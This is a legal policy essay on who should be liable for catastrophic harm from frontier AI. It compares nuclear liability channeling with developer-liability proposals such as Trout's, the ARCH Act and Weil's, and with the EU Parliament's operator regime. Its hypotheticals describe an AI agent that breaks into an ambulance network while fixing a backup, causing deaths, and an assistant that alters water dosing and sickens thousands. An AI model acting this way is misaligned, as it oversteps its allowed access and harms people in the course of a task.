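# Choosing a Single Liable Party for Harm from Frontier AI

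## How nuclear law makes one operator liable

Under most nuclear liability laws, a person harmed by a reactor accident claims compensation from the company that runs the plant. The victim has to prove little more than the damage and that a nuclear accident at that plant caused it. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless, or find out whether a designer, a valve maker or a control-room crew was at fault. Lawyers call this arrangement channeling, because the law directs all liability for a kind of accident to one party chosen in advance.

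Some writers on AI policy want a similar rule for catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. But many companies contribute to such a model, and it is not obvious which of them corresponds to the company that runs a reactor. The nuclear rules deserve a close look because they depend on facts about reactors that may have no counterpart in AI.

Channeling replaces the rules of ordinary accident law. Suppose a valve fails at a power station and the wind carries radioactive material over a nearby town. Under those rules, a resident could sue the utility for poor maintenance, the valve's manufacturer for a defective product, and perhaps the engineers who specified the valve. Each would blame the others. If a court found more than one of them responsible for the same loss, it might hold them jointly and severally liable, which means the resident could collect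 the whole sum from any one of them, and the one who paid would have to seek shares from the rest. This protects the resident if one defendant is bankrupt, but the resident still has to prove a case against at least one defendant. The commentary in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) gives that burden as a main reason for a special regime, because several people could have caused the damage and victims would struggle to establish which of them was legally liable.

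### Legal channeling

Two treaties contain the rule in its strict form. The Paris Convention of 1960 binds sixteen states, most of them in western Europe, and the parties to the Vienna Convention of 1963 are mostly outside that region. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, reported in *Liability for Nuclear Damage* that about 92 reactors were operating under the Paris Convention and about 78 under the Vienna Convention in April 2026.

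Both treaties make the operator strictly liable, meaning that a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, the operator owes compensation once a claimant proves that a nuclear incident in its installation, or involving material from it, caused the damage. The Paris Convention dispenses with fault on two grounds: the special danger of the activity and the difficulty of proving negligence in such a technical industry. However, the operator is not liable for damage due directly to war or insurrection, and national law may let a court reduce the award of a victim who was grossly negligent or meant to cause harm.

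Strict liability alone would still leave the valve manufacturer open to a lawsuit. Legal channeling prevents this by allowing victims to sue only the chosen party. Article 6 of the Paris Convention allows a claim against the operator or, where national law permits, directly against its insurer, and provides that no other person is liable. The resident therefore has no case against the manufacturer, no matter how defective the valve was. Liability that rests on one party alone is called exclusive liability. The few exceptions are narrow, and some concern nuclear material in transit.

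After paying the town, the utility would normally seek recourse, which means recovering some or all of the money from another party, such as the valve manufacturer. The Paris Convention bars this too, with two exceptions. The operator can pursue an individual who caused the damage on purpose, though not that individual's employer, and it can pursue anyone who expressly agreed to recourse in a contract. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency explains that if recourse were generally allowed, every supplier would have to insure itself against a risk that the operator's policy already covers, and victims would gain nothing from the duplication.

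In exchange, the operator must hold insurance or other financial security. Each member state must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per accident (€70 million for installations that pose less danger), and may set it higher or leave it unlimited. The operator is liable for nuclear damage only under the convention, so a claimant dissatisfied with the outcome cannot sue the operator again under ordinary tort law.

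Joint and several liability still applies when one accident makes more than one *operator* liable, but no operator pays more than its own limit.

The commentary gives two main reasons for concentrating liability on one party. Insurers can cover only a limited amount of nuclear risk, and one policy uses that capacity better than dozens. Having a single defendant also avoids a long series of suits and countersuits. Both reasons would also support making the reactor's builder liable. The choice of the operator rests on a separate judgment that operators "are in the best position to ensure the safety" of their installations. Few people would dispute that for a reactor, but who controls the danger has to be judged afresh for any other technology.

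### Economic channeling

The American rule is older and looser. The US government and military ran every nuclear facility in the country until 1954, when Congress let private companies in. Ordinary tort law then exposed designers, contractors and component makers to liability along with the utilities, according to Abraham's *Nuclear Liability*, and this deterred investment. Private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant, according to *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins, 2019), and the losses people feared were many times that.

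Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The operator bought as much private insurance as it could, and the government added up to $500 million in indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's liability. The drafters chose that number because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. In 1975 Congress replaced the government's money for large reactors with a pool that their owners fund.

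Under the Act's economic channeling, courts can still hold others liable, but the chosen party's insurance or indemnity pays for them. Suppose the same valve fails at a plant in Pennsylvania. The statute, in the U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare*, makes financial protection a condition of a reactor license, so the utility had to have cover before it ran the plant. After the accident, the resident may sue the utility, the valve manufacturer, or both. The defendants or the regulator can have every such suit moved to the federal district court for the place where the accident happened. If that court finds the manufacturer liable, the utility's policy pays on the manufacturer's behalf, and the industry pool pays once the policy is exhausted.

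Insurers call this "omnibus" cover. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* describes it as protection for anyone who may be legally responsible, "regardless of their identity or relationship" to the license holder. It covers the designer, the builder, the valve manufacturer and the maintenance contractor. Because the same money covers all of them, a claimant gains little by searching for the right defendant and can bring the claim to the license holder. Some firms evidently still want their own policies, since the nuclear insurance pools had written 166 for suppliers and transporters as of January 2019.

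American law sets fault aside in fewer cases. The statute lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, require insurance and indemnity agreements to waive any defense based on the fault or innocence of the parties they cover. This comes close to strict liability, but the waiver applies only in an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The commission decides what counts as one, and Dobbins points out that courts cannot review its decision. After a smaller accident, the resident may still have to argue about who was careless.

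The cover comes in layers. The figures in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, current as of July 2025, are these:

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million per site |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 participating reactors, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion |
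| Surcharge, if a court finds the first two layers may fall short | The same owners | Up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor |

Together they come to more than $16 billion. The statute also limits the combined liability of everyone covered to that total, so the valve manufacturer owes nothing above it. If the damage exceeds the total, Congress must review the accident and decide on further relief. Saying that "the operator" pays is a simplification in the American case, because the first half-billion would come from that operator's insurance and the rest from reactor operators as a class. Nearly all of the money would therefore come from companies whose only connection to the accident is that they also own reactors.

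The one serious test was the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Insurance representatives reached the area the next day, and within a week of the accident they had advanced money to 2,400 people. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for Congress, notes that the cover extends to precautionary evacuations and the living expenses of people who leave. Adjusters could therefore pay for families' hotel rooms without first establishing who had caused the accident. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and claims and legal costs came to about $71 million in total.

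That is good evidence that channeling can get people paid quickly, but weak evidence about catastrophes. The American Nuclear Society reports that no accident has ever drawn on the industry pool, and it puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan above $200 billion, more than twelve times what the American layers hold. Channeling determines who pays first, but it does not by itself ensure that there is enough money to cover the harm.

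Legal channeling grew out of the American scheme. A 1959 report by Harvard Law School and the Atomic Industrial Forum argued that a supplier loses control of a component on delivery and so should no longer be liable for it. Abraham observes that no other industry had freed its suppliers from liability in this way. The idea has since had dissenters, including India. The two forms of channeling can also be combined. The Paris Convention is based on legal channeling, but Greece joined it with a reservation that allows economic channeling. Greece reserved the right to leave people other than the operator liable, provided that the operator's insurance or the state covered them in full, including the cost of defending unjustified claims.

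The practical difference is small for a victim but larger for a supplier, because under the American rule a court can still examine the supplier's conduct and find the supplier liable, even though another party's insurance pays.

### How the law knows who the operator is

All of this works only because people don't have to argue, after an accident, about who the operator was. There are four reasons they don't have to.

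1. A public authority names the operator beforehand. The Paris Convention defines the operator as whoever the competent authority has designated or recognized as such. That is normally the license holder, but a state may choose another entity, and the court has to accept its choice. American law gets to the same place by making it unlawful to possess or use a reactor without a license, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)* summarizes, and by putting the insurance duty on the licensee.

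2. The danger sits at a fixed site. Liability attaches to a particular installation at a known address. Where one operator runs several installations side by side, a state can treat them as a single installation, which saves victims from having to prove which building the release came from.

3. Somebody has physical custody of the material. If fuel has passed through several installations and causes damage while it is in one of them, only the operator of that last installation is liable, and every earlier holder drops out. Special rules deal with material that is in transit or stolen, and they too look for an operator who had charge of it. The law can work this way because a fuel rod is only ever in one place.

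4. One regulator oversees the whole arrangement. In the United States the commission that issues the license also sets the insurance requirement and collects proof of it. A plant cannot lawfully start up first and look for cover later.

Any plan to channel liability for AI has to meet these conditions or find substitutes for them. They are not equally important. A state could create the first and fourth by passing a law, but the second and third depend on the physical properties of nuclear fuel and plants, which no legislature can give to software.

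### Who is who in an AI accident

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a large general-purpose model on thousands of chips in data centers rented from a cloud provider. A second company trains the finished model further on manuals for industrial machinery. A third builds the result into an assistant for running water-treatment plants and sells it to cities. One city's water department starts using it. Months later, the assistant changes the chemical dosing, and thousands of people fall ill.

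The first company is the developer, which trains a model and decides whether and how to release it. The second is a fine-tuner, a party other than the original developer that trains an existing model further to produce a derivative model. If the developer had released the model with open weights (parameters that anyone can download), the fine-tuner could be a firm or a teenager the developer had never heard of. The third company is a deployer because it uses a model to serve its customers. The water department is technically a deployer too, since it uses the model for itself. The cloud provider and its chip maker are suppliers, as is anyone who sold data or software tools to the others.

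All the nuclear terms apply here too. Under strict liability, the sick residents would not have to show that anyone had been careless, which could be hard when the cause may lie somewhere among billions of numerical parameters. Under joint and several liability, they could collect everything from the richest of these companies, which would then have to recover the others' shares itself. A developer that had paid might seek recourse against the company that built the assistant, and a cloud provider that foresaw all this might have refused to rent out its machines without an indemnity from the developer. Under legal channeling, the residents could sue only one defendant, fixed by statute. Under economic channeling, they could sue any of the companies, and one company's insurance would pay for whichever of them lost.

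Nothing in this case marks out one of these parties the way a license marks out a reactor's operator. The water department runs the assistant but has little idea how it works. The developer knows the model best but may never have learned that anyone was using it to dose drinking water. The model may run in the cloud provider's building, but copies of it also exist in a dozen other buildings.

The roles also overlap. Google designs its own chips, rents out computing, trains frontier models and builds them into products that it sells under its own name, so for some accidents it would be supplier, developer and deployer at once. The choice of role then hardly matters, because every rule would make the same company liable. When the roles fall to different firms, the choice does matter, but the word "operator" does little to identify the liable firm. Authors who want to make the operator of an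 AI system liable all mean a party that controls the risk, but they disagree on which party that is.

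## The case for making the developer liable alone

One view is that the developer should bear all of the risk because it controls the risk. The company that trained the model would take the place of the reactor operator. It would pay for any catastrophe the model causes, no matter who was using it, and victims could not sue anyone else. Several proposals would make developers strictly liable, but only one of them clearly bars suits against other parties.

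The proposals respond to a gap in American law. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, but an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, might break into a computer network without anyone intending it. Lawyers also disagree about whether the company that built the model or the business that used it would be to blame, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in that article that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

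The principle that creators should pay has support in the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Bessent thinks existing liability law can do this better than new rules, while the proposals below would all change the law.

### Trout's proposal

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) is the most direct attempt to apply the nuclear model to AI. It proposes that developers of frontier models should have limited, strict and exclusive liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout does not settle on a definition, but a law might define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the involvement of weapons of mass destruction, or harm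 to critical infrastructure.

That definition determines whom victims can sue, because smaller accidents would stay under ordinary law. If the water-treatment assistant poisons thousands of people, they can sue only the developer, but if it poisons six, they can sue other parties too, unless the same fault could easily have poisoned thousands. Somebody has to decide which kind of accident it was before the victims know whom to sue. In American nuclear law, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes a similar decision when it declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", but Trout names no equivalent body for AI.

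Once an event qualified, the developer would lose most of its defenses, including the defense that it had been careful. It could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit their own losses.

Trout gives several reasons for choosing the developer. Earlier economic studies tend to find that developers are the least-cost avoiders, and that the people running a system can do less to prevent harm as it becomes more autonomous. Trout also argues from fairness, drawing on the legal literature, that a party should be strictly liable when it exposes others to far more risk than they expose it to. People who drink tap water, for example, pose no danger to a company that trains models. Large developers can also absorb or spread the cost of an accident better than most of their customers can.

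These reasons support making the developer strictly liable, but they do not justify making everyone else immune, since a law could let the residents collect from the developer and also sue the company that built the assistant. Trout relies on two further arguments for making only the developer liable, both familiar from nuclear law.

The first argument for making the developer liable alone is that it reduces litigation. With only one possible defendant, the main questions left are whether the model caused the illness and how much the developer owes.

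The second argument is that exclusive liability makes more insurance available to compensate victims. Suppose, using invented figures, that insurers will risk at most $10 billion on a single AI accident. If the developer, the fine-tuner, the assistant's maker, the city and the cloud provider can all be sued, all five will want insurance, and one accident might trigger all five policies, so insurers can sell each of them only $2 billion of cover. If a court then finds only the developer liable, the victims can claim $2 billion, and the other $8 billion is of no use to them. Under exclusive liability, insurers could sell the full $10 billion to the developer. This is what Trout means by saying that exclusivity reduces insurers' aggregate risk, which keeps premiums down and frees up capacity.

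*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), which examines when insurers make their customers safer, adds a reason for holding developers liable rather than deployers. For frontier AI, it recommends that a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover a few major developers against catastrophe. It concludes that exclusive or no-fault liability fits this arrangement best. An insurer can send engineers to inspect a handful of companies, as American nuclear insurers already do with reactors, but it could hardly inspect every business that uses a model. A sole insurer would also have reason to fund safety research, because no competitor could benefit from the results for free.

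Trout now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the subject, but the article openly discusses the difficulties. It describes insurers that underpriced risks to win market share and others that encouraged superficial compliance among customers. Trout also expects that the specialized insurer would not be created unless the law required developers to buy cover.

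The insurance argument is a good argument for having one policy per accident, but that doesn't require exclusive liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the operator's insurance pays on behalf of whoever loses in court. A developer's policy could likewise cover deployers and cloud providers, and victims could still sue any of them. Trout cites the American nuclear regime as the precedent, but the proposed exclusivity is closer to the Paris Convention's. Compared with the American rule, exclusivity mainly reduces litigation, but courts lose the chance to examine what a deployer did.

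If only the developer can be sued, the money available to pay claims against it also matters much more. Trout proposes compulsory insurance and a cap on liability, and suggests that a cap far above $200 billion would discourage activity without making developers more careful. A victim whose losses exceeded an ordinary cap could try suing another company, but if the capped developer is the only party anyone can sue, that victim has to turn to the government. Trout accepts this and would have a public reinsurance or indemnity scheme cover risks that are too large to insure.

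### The ARCH Act

The most detailed legal text for developer liability is the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill written for state legislatures to adopt. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published it in July 2026. The bill classifies developing, training and releasing a frontier model as an "abnormally dangerous activity". Courts use this category for activities such as blasting, which remain dangerous even when done carefully, and whoever carries them out is liable for the damage regardless of fault.

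The bill applies only to catastrophic harm, which section 3(2) defines as any of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion of property damage;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of other assets vital to the state's security, economy, public health or safety.

The first three do not have to happen at once. Deaths and injuries count if they reach the threshold over any twelve months, across all of a single developer's models. The deaths of a hundred unrelated people who followed a chatbot's medical advice could therefore be a catastrophe under the bill, even though nobody would have noticed a disaster. The infrastructure test has no numerical threshold, so courts would have to decide what "significant" means. Near misses do not count, though Trout would include them.

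The water-treatment accident passes easily. Thousands of people are ill, and a water system is critical infrastructure.

To be a frontier developer under Section 3(5), a company must have carried out at least one training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform during training. The number is in square brackets, which in a model bill usually means that each state can choose its own. The company must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The bill's definition of a frontier model includes no computing figure. It requires that the model can handle at least two domains of cognitive activity, such as language and planning, and that it could cause harm on the scale listed above. The Future of Life Institute's briefing for legislators, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), instead applies the threshold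 to the models, describing them as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Oddly, a company that has crossed the bill's computation threshold once is liable for its smaller models too, if they are dangerous enough, but the bill makes no one liable when a company that has never crossed the threshold builds an equally dangerous model.

The threshold is a partial substitute for a reactor license, because a company can know before any accident that it is likely to be the liable party. But the bill does not create an authority to list frontier developers. After a catastrophe, a company could still argue in court that its training run fell short of the threshold or that its model lacked the necessary capabilities. A reactor operator cannot dispute its designation in this way.

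If the company does qualify, section 5(b) makes it strictly liable. Under section 4(b), it cannot defend itself by saying that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The Future of Life Institute defends strict liability mainly by arguing that victims "can't prove what they can't see". The company holds the records of how it designed, trained and tested its model, so requiring proof of negligence would leave many victims with nothing.

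Section 6(a) then exempts everyone except frontier developers in the model's chain of development. The exempt parties are deployers, resellers, companies that build a model into their own products, cloud and other infrastructure providers, end users, suppliers of data and tools, and accredited universities. An exempt party must not be under common management with the developer, and a cloud provider loses its exemption if it directs or materially shapes how the model is designed, trained or released. Google, for example, could not avoid liability for its own model by claiming the exemption for cloud providers.

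In the water-treatment case, the city, the assistant's maker and the cloud provider would all be exempt. The fine-tuner would be exempt too, unless it was itself a frontier developer.

The last important clause, Section 7(c), voids contract terms that shift the cost of a judgment from the developer to smaller companies. Without it, the developer could remain legally liable but use its terms of service to make the assistant's maker, a much smaller company, reimburse it. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use such terms to push liability onto small firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Section 7(c) also overrides terms that would force victims into arbitration or limit what they can recover.

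The ARCH Act is stricter than nuclear law about indemnity agreements. The Paris Convention lets a nuclear operator recover compensation from anyone who expressly agreed to this in a contract, but the Act forbids a developer from making such an agreement with its customers.

However, the wording may be too broad. It voids any contractual provision requiring a person "other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify or defend a frontier developer for liability under the Act. A liability insurance policy contains such a provision, and the bill makes no exception for insurers. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, since its stated target is contracts with downstream businesses. But a legislature that wanted to combine the ARCH Act with Trout's compulsory insurance would need to rewrite the clause first.

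### Why the ARCH Act is not full channeling

Two features make the ARCH Act looser than legal channeling, although its list of exemptions makes it look like channeling and its sponsor's briefing says that liability "falls only on frontier AI developers".

The bill may make several developers liable. Section 5(c) imposes joint and several liability on all the frontier developers in the "chain of development", including the developer of an earlier model from which the harmful one derives. If one frontier company built its model on another's, the residents could collect full damages from either. The company that paid could then seek a contribution from the other, and a court would have to work out how much of the harm each had caused. Nuclear law avoids most of this by basing liability on custody of the material. The bill does exclude developers whose contribution was too remote, but courts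 would have to decide that too.

More importantly, the exempt parties are exempt only from liability under the ARCH Act. Section 6(c) preserves their liability under every other law, and under section 8 the Act adds a basis for liability without limiting any existing claim, including claims for negligence, product liability, fraud and breach of warranty. The residents could therefore sue the developer under the Act and the assistant's maker for negligence, possibly in the same lawsuit. They would have to prove the maker's negligence, as they would today.

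This is evidently deliberate. The Future of Life Institute published the ARCH Act with a companion bill on defective AI products, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). According to the institute's one-page summary (2026), developers, distributors and deployers can all be jointly and severally liable under the companion bill, with shares based on what each contributed to the harm. In a state that passed both bills, the assistant's maker could be exempt under one and liable under the other for the same accident.

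The assistant's maker would still need its own insurance and lawyers, so the bill would bring few of the savings that Trout expects from exclusivity. But victims suing the developer would need to prove only that the model caused catastrophic harm. Many might sue only the developer, particularly if it was also the richest company involved. In practice, the result could be much like channeling for as long as the developer had the money to pay.

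A developer that is solely liable might not have the money to pay victims. The ARCH Act does not require developers to carry insurance, and it sets no cap on the damages they owe. A sufficiently bad accident could bankrupt the developer, but sections 6(c) and 8 would still let victims pursue someone else. Nuclear law can bar claims against other defendants because it ensures beforehand that the operator has cover. Since the ARCH Act has no such requirement, the Future of Life Institute was right to leave those claims available.

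### Weil's strict liability and the CLAIM Act

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues for strict liability by the same reasoning as the ARCH Act, comparing frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites off a neighbor's hand, the owner pays, even if the owner took reasonable precautions. Weil's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for changes that would make AI companies answer for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks.

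In AXRP's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil calls some harms "practically non-compensable". Nobody could sue after human extinction, and no court could enforce a judgment if the legal system had collapsed. Even an accident that killed a million people would produce damages beyond what any company or plausible insurance policy could pay. Ordinary strict liability therefore gives a developer little reason to worry about the part of a loss it could never be made to pay.

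His answer is punitive damages, which are damages on top of what the victim lost. Courts would use them in smaller cases to charge a company for the size of the risks it irresponsibly created, as described in an episode of a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*. Some invented figures show how this could work. Say that releasing a certain model carries a 1% chance of a modest accident, and a separate one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. If the law values a life at $10 million, the expected cost of the second risk is

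0.000001 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $10 million.

No one could collect that money after the catastrophe. A court could collect it only after the modest accident, which happens in one release out of a hundred. To make the developer pay the full $10 million per release on average, the court would have to add $1 billion to the damages each time the modest accident occurred.

A court would struggle to estimate the one-in-a-million figure, and a small error would change the award enormously. Still, the idea explains why Weil concentrates on developers. The extra damages are a charge for creating a danger, so a company that created the danger has to pay them.

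This argument does not require anyone else to be immune from liability, and Weil does not appear to want that. The same podcast episode covers how model creators, application developers and users should share responsibility, which exclusive liability would rule out.

The last of these proposals is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, which U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026. Her press release, as carried by Targeted News Service, presents it as a way to hold developers accountable for harms caused by their agents. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, which is, in effect, strict liability. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the aim is to make it easier for third parties to sue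 developers.

A law could do that and either let victims still sue deployers or forbid them to. The published descriptions of the CLAIM Act do not establish which it would do, so it would be a mistake to count it as a proposal for channeling.

| Proposal | Who is strictly liable | For what | Is the liability exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developers of frontier models | Critical AI Occurrences, including near misses | Yes |
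| ARCH Act | Frontier developers in the chain of development | Deaths, injuries, damage or disruption above the thresholds | No, other claims survive |
| Weil | Developers of frontier AI | Harm from an abnormally dangerous activity | No |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Developers | Harm their agents cause | Not established |

Congress has not settled on making only the developer liable. Less than a week before Trahan's draft appeared, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents that would make both operators and developers liable (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

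### Uses the developer did not foresee

The obvious objection to all of these proposals is that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything people will do with it. In the water-treatment case, the developer may never have heard of the city, let alone tested the model on its dosing equipment. Making the developer pay looks unfair, and also pointless if the developer could not have prevented the harm.

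Supporters reply that strict liability has never depended on foreseeing the particular accident. A blasting contractor is liable for a window broken by rubble, even if no one could have predicted which window would break, because the contractor chose to do something that endangers other people even when done carefully. Weil thinks the same is true of a company that trains a frontier model. The ARCH Act follows this reasoning when it rules out the defense that a model behaved unexpectedly. Foreseeability can still matter, though, because the bill lets a developer escape liability if its contribution was too remote to be a "proximate cause", and courts often decide that partly by asking what the defendant could have foreseen.

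Advocates of developer liability also argue that the alternatives are worse. If the developer does not pay for an unforeseen failure, the loss falls on the victims or on a customer who knew even less about the model. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is skeptical of expanding AI liability but concedes that advocates have a point. It asks whether users should bear all these risks when many are individuals and small businesses "with little or no technical expertise".

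A developer that expects to pay for harm it didn't foresee has a reason to look for dangers before release. It might ask customers what they plan to do with the model, charge more for dangerous uses, or refuse to let the model help run a water supply until someone has tested it for that use. If it finds no useful precaution, it can still release fewer models or release them later. Trout expects insurers to help by working out how a catastrophe could unfold, as they do for nuclear reactors, because there are too few past accidents to calculate the odds from.

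These replies work well when the model does something nobody expected, but less well when a deployer has been reckless. Suppose the developer's instructions said to keep a fixed limit on chemical doses, and the assistant's maker removed the limit because it slowed the product down. Strict liability for the developer would still get the residents paid, which is a good reason to have it, but making that liability exclusive would prevent them from suing the assistant's maker. The defenses that Trout preserves would not help the developer, because they concern wrongdoing by the claimant, and the assistant's maker is not the claimant. Trout does not explain whether the developer could later recover its money from the assistant's maker.

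Under the ARCH Act, the residents could also sue the assistant's maker for negligence, which gives deployers a reason to be careful. A rule that made only the developer liable would need another way to give them that reason, such as letting the developer seek compensation from a deployer that ignored its safety instructions. Without such a provision, the case for making developers strictly liable is considerably stronger than the case for making them liable alone.

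## The case for making whoever runs the system liable

The opposite view starts with defendants like the company that made the assistant and removed the dose limit. It holds that whoever controls how a system is used should be liable, as is the case for cars in many countries. A car's owner did not design the brakes, but decides who drives the car and whether to service it, and benefits from having it. If the car hits a pedestrian, the owner or the owner's insurer pays, and the pedestrian does not have to investigate the brakes first.

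A business that deploys a model is in a similar position. It picks the task, connects the model to pumps or bank accounts, and decides whether a person must approve the model's actions. The developer makes none of those choices. The deployer at least knows what the model is being used for, though that doesn't settle how much harm it can prevent.

### The European Parliament's two operators

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution of October 2020, is the fullest attempt to write this view into law. It asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to put forward an attached draft regulation. The Commission never did, and the EU later revised its product liability law instead.

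The resolution focuses on the operator because the operator controls a risk, "comparable to an owner of a car", and is often the first party a victim can identify. Someone hit by a delivery robot has no contract with anyone involved and may not have known that an AI system was nearby. Under ordinary law, that person would have to prove that the operator was careless, which would be hard when nobody can easily reconstruct why the robot moved as it did.

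The draft then defined two kinds of operator. The *frontend operator* is a person or company that has some control over a risk connected with the system and benefits from its operation. The *backend operator* continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and an essential support service, which also gives it some control over the risk. In the robot's case, the delivery company would be the frontend operator, and a software firm that updates the navigation every week and supplies the maps would be the backend operator.

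The drafters wanted liability to follow control, but they found that more than one party could reasonably be called the operator of the same system. The frontend operator usually makes the main decision to use it, but according to the draft's recitals (its explanatory preamble), the backend operator may have more control over the danger. This makes it harder to identify AI's equivalent of a reactor operator.

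The idea of an AI operator goes back to the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, an independent group that the European Commission set up. The resolution cites the group's report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). The idea is also associated with the law professor Christiane Wendehorst. A volume by Geistfeld, Karner and colleagues reprints the report alongside a study of software safety and liability by Wendehorst and Yannic Duller.

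The draft makes operators of high-risk systems strictly liable. They cannot avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously, but they are not liable for harm caused by force majeure, meaning extraordinary outside events. Both kinds of operator must have insurance. An annex would list every high-risk type of system and the critical sectors where people use it, and the Commission would review the list at least every six months.

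For systems not on the list, an operator is liable only if it was at fault. The law presumes fault, but the operator can rebut the presumption by showing that it chose a suitable system, put it into service properly, monitored it and installed the updates.

The car comparison is most visible in the compensation limits. A strictly liable operator owes at most €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage and serious non-physical harm. These limits apply to the combined claims of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If the water-treatment assistant made 5,000 people ill in one operation, they would share at most €2 million, an average of €400 each. The Paris Convention's normal minimum for a nuclear operator is 350 times that €2 million limit.

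Victims could still bring other claims, for instance under product liability law, and the recitals encourage governments to set up temporary compensation funds for disasters that far exceed the limits. But limits this low would make the draft almost useless for catastrophes. The same problem could arise with other laws that make deployers liable, because a deployer may be a small business or a city department, and the law can't require it to buy more insurance than it can afford.

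### Sharing the bill

When a system has several operators, the draft makes them jointly and severally liable. Suppose a court awards the residents €2 million and decides that the city had a quarter of the control over the risk and the assistant's maker had three quarters. The residents can collect the whole €2 million from the city. Once it has paid them in full, the city can recover €1.5 million from the assistant's maker. If the maker is bankrupt, the city bears that loss too.

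Nuclear law avoids this second stage by barring almost all recourse, so the draft is not a channeling scheme in either sense. It gives victims several possible defendants and postpones the argument about control until the victims have been paid. This helps victims, but it means the operators insure against the same accident several times over, a duplication that Trout's exclusive liability would remove.

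An operator that has compensated the victims can also seek redress from the producer of a defective system. The draft needed a further rule for companies that are operator and producer at once, and this rule matters a great deal for frontier AI, because a developer that hosts its own model could easily be both. Article 11 of the draft distinguishes three situations:

- If the frontend operator is also the producer, the draft regulation applies, and the company is strictly liable as an operator.
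- If the backend operator is also the producer, the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive applies to it instead.
- If the system has only one operator and that operator is also the producer, the draft regulation applies.

The directive requires a victim to prove that the product was defective, while the draft requires the victim of a high-risk system to prove only that the system caused the harm. A developer that counts as a backend operator would therefore be better off if it also counted as a producer.

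In 2020 it was unclear whether the directive covered software, so some developers might have remained strictly liable as backend operators. But the same resolution urged the Commission to settle this by widening the term "producer" to include developers and backend operators. If the Commission had followed both recommendations, backend operators would generally have left the strict regime, and the frontend operator would often have been the only party strictly liable. That is close to making the deployer solely liable, though nothing in the resolution suggests this was intended.

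### Applying the definitions to an agent

The drafters were thinking of machines such as robots and vehicles, where the company that deploys the machine and the company that maintains its software are fairly easy to tell apart. These roles are harder to distinguish with today's AI agents.

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs an agent on its own servers. A company that maintains computer systems for hospitals configures the agent, giving it standing instructions, passwords and software tools. A hospital asks the agent to get a failed backup working by morning. While searching for a missing file, the agent breaks into the regional ambulance service's network and disables it, and several people die waiting for help.

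| Party | Case for calling it a frontend operator | Case for calling it a backend operator |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | It filters what the agent does and earns a fee for each task | It updates the model and keeps it running |
| Maintenance company | It chose the agent's tools and permissions and profits from the service | It writes the standing instructions and supplies data and support |
| Hospital | It set the task and benefits from the result | None |

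All three could be frontend operators, and two could also be backend operators. This is partly because the draft defines control to include any action that influences how the system operates, such as determining the input. Anyone who types a request to an agent does that. The recitals are meant to exclude ordinary users by making a user liable under the regulation only if the user "also qualifies as an operator", but this doesn't help much when the definition of an operator is wide enough to include the user.

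The confusion may not matter to the victims' families, since they can sue all three companies and let them argue later. It matters more to the developer, which is also the producer. If the developer were classed as a frontend operator, it would be strictly liable if the agent were on the high-risk list, but as a backend operator with the same servers and model, it would be liable only if the families proved a defect. The labels also matter before any accident, because each company has to decide what insurance to buy without an authority to tell it which kind of operator it is.

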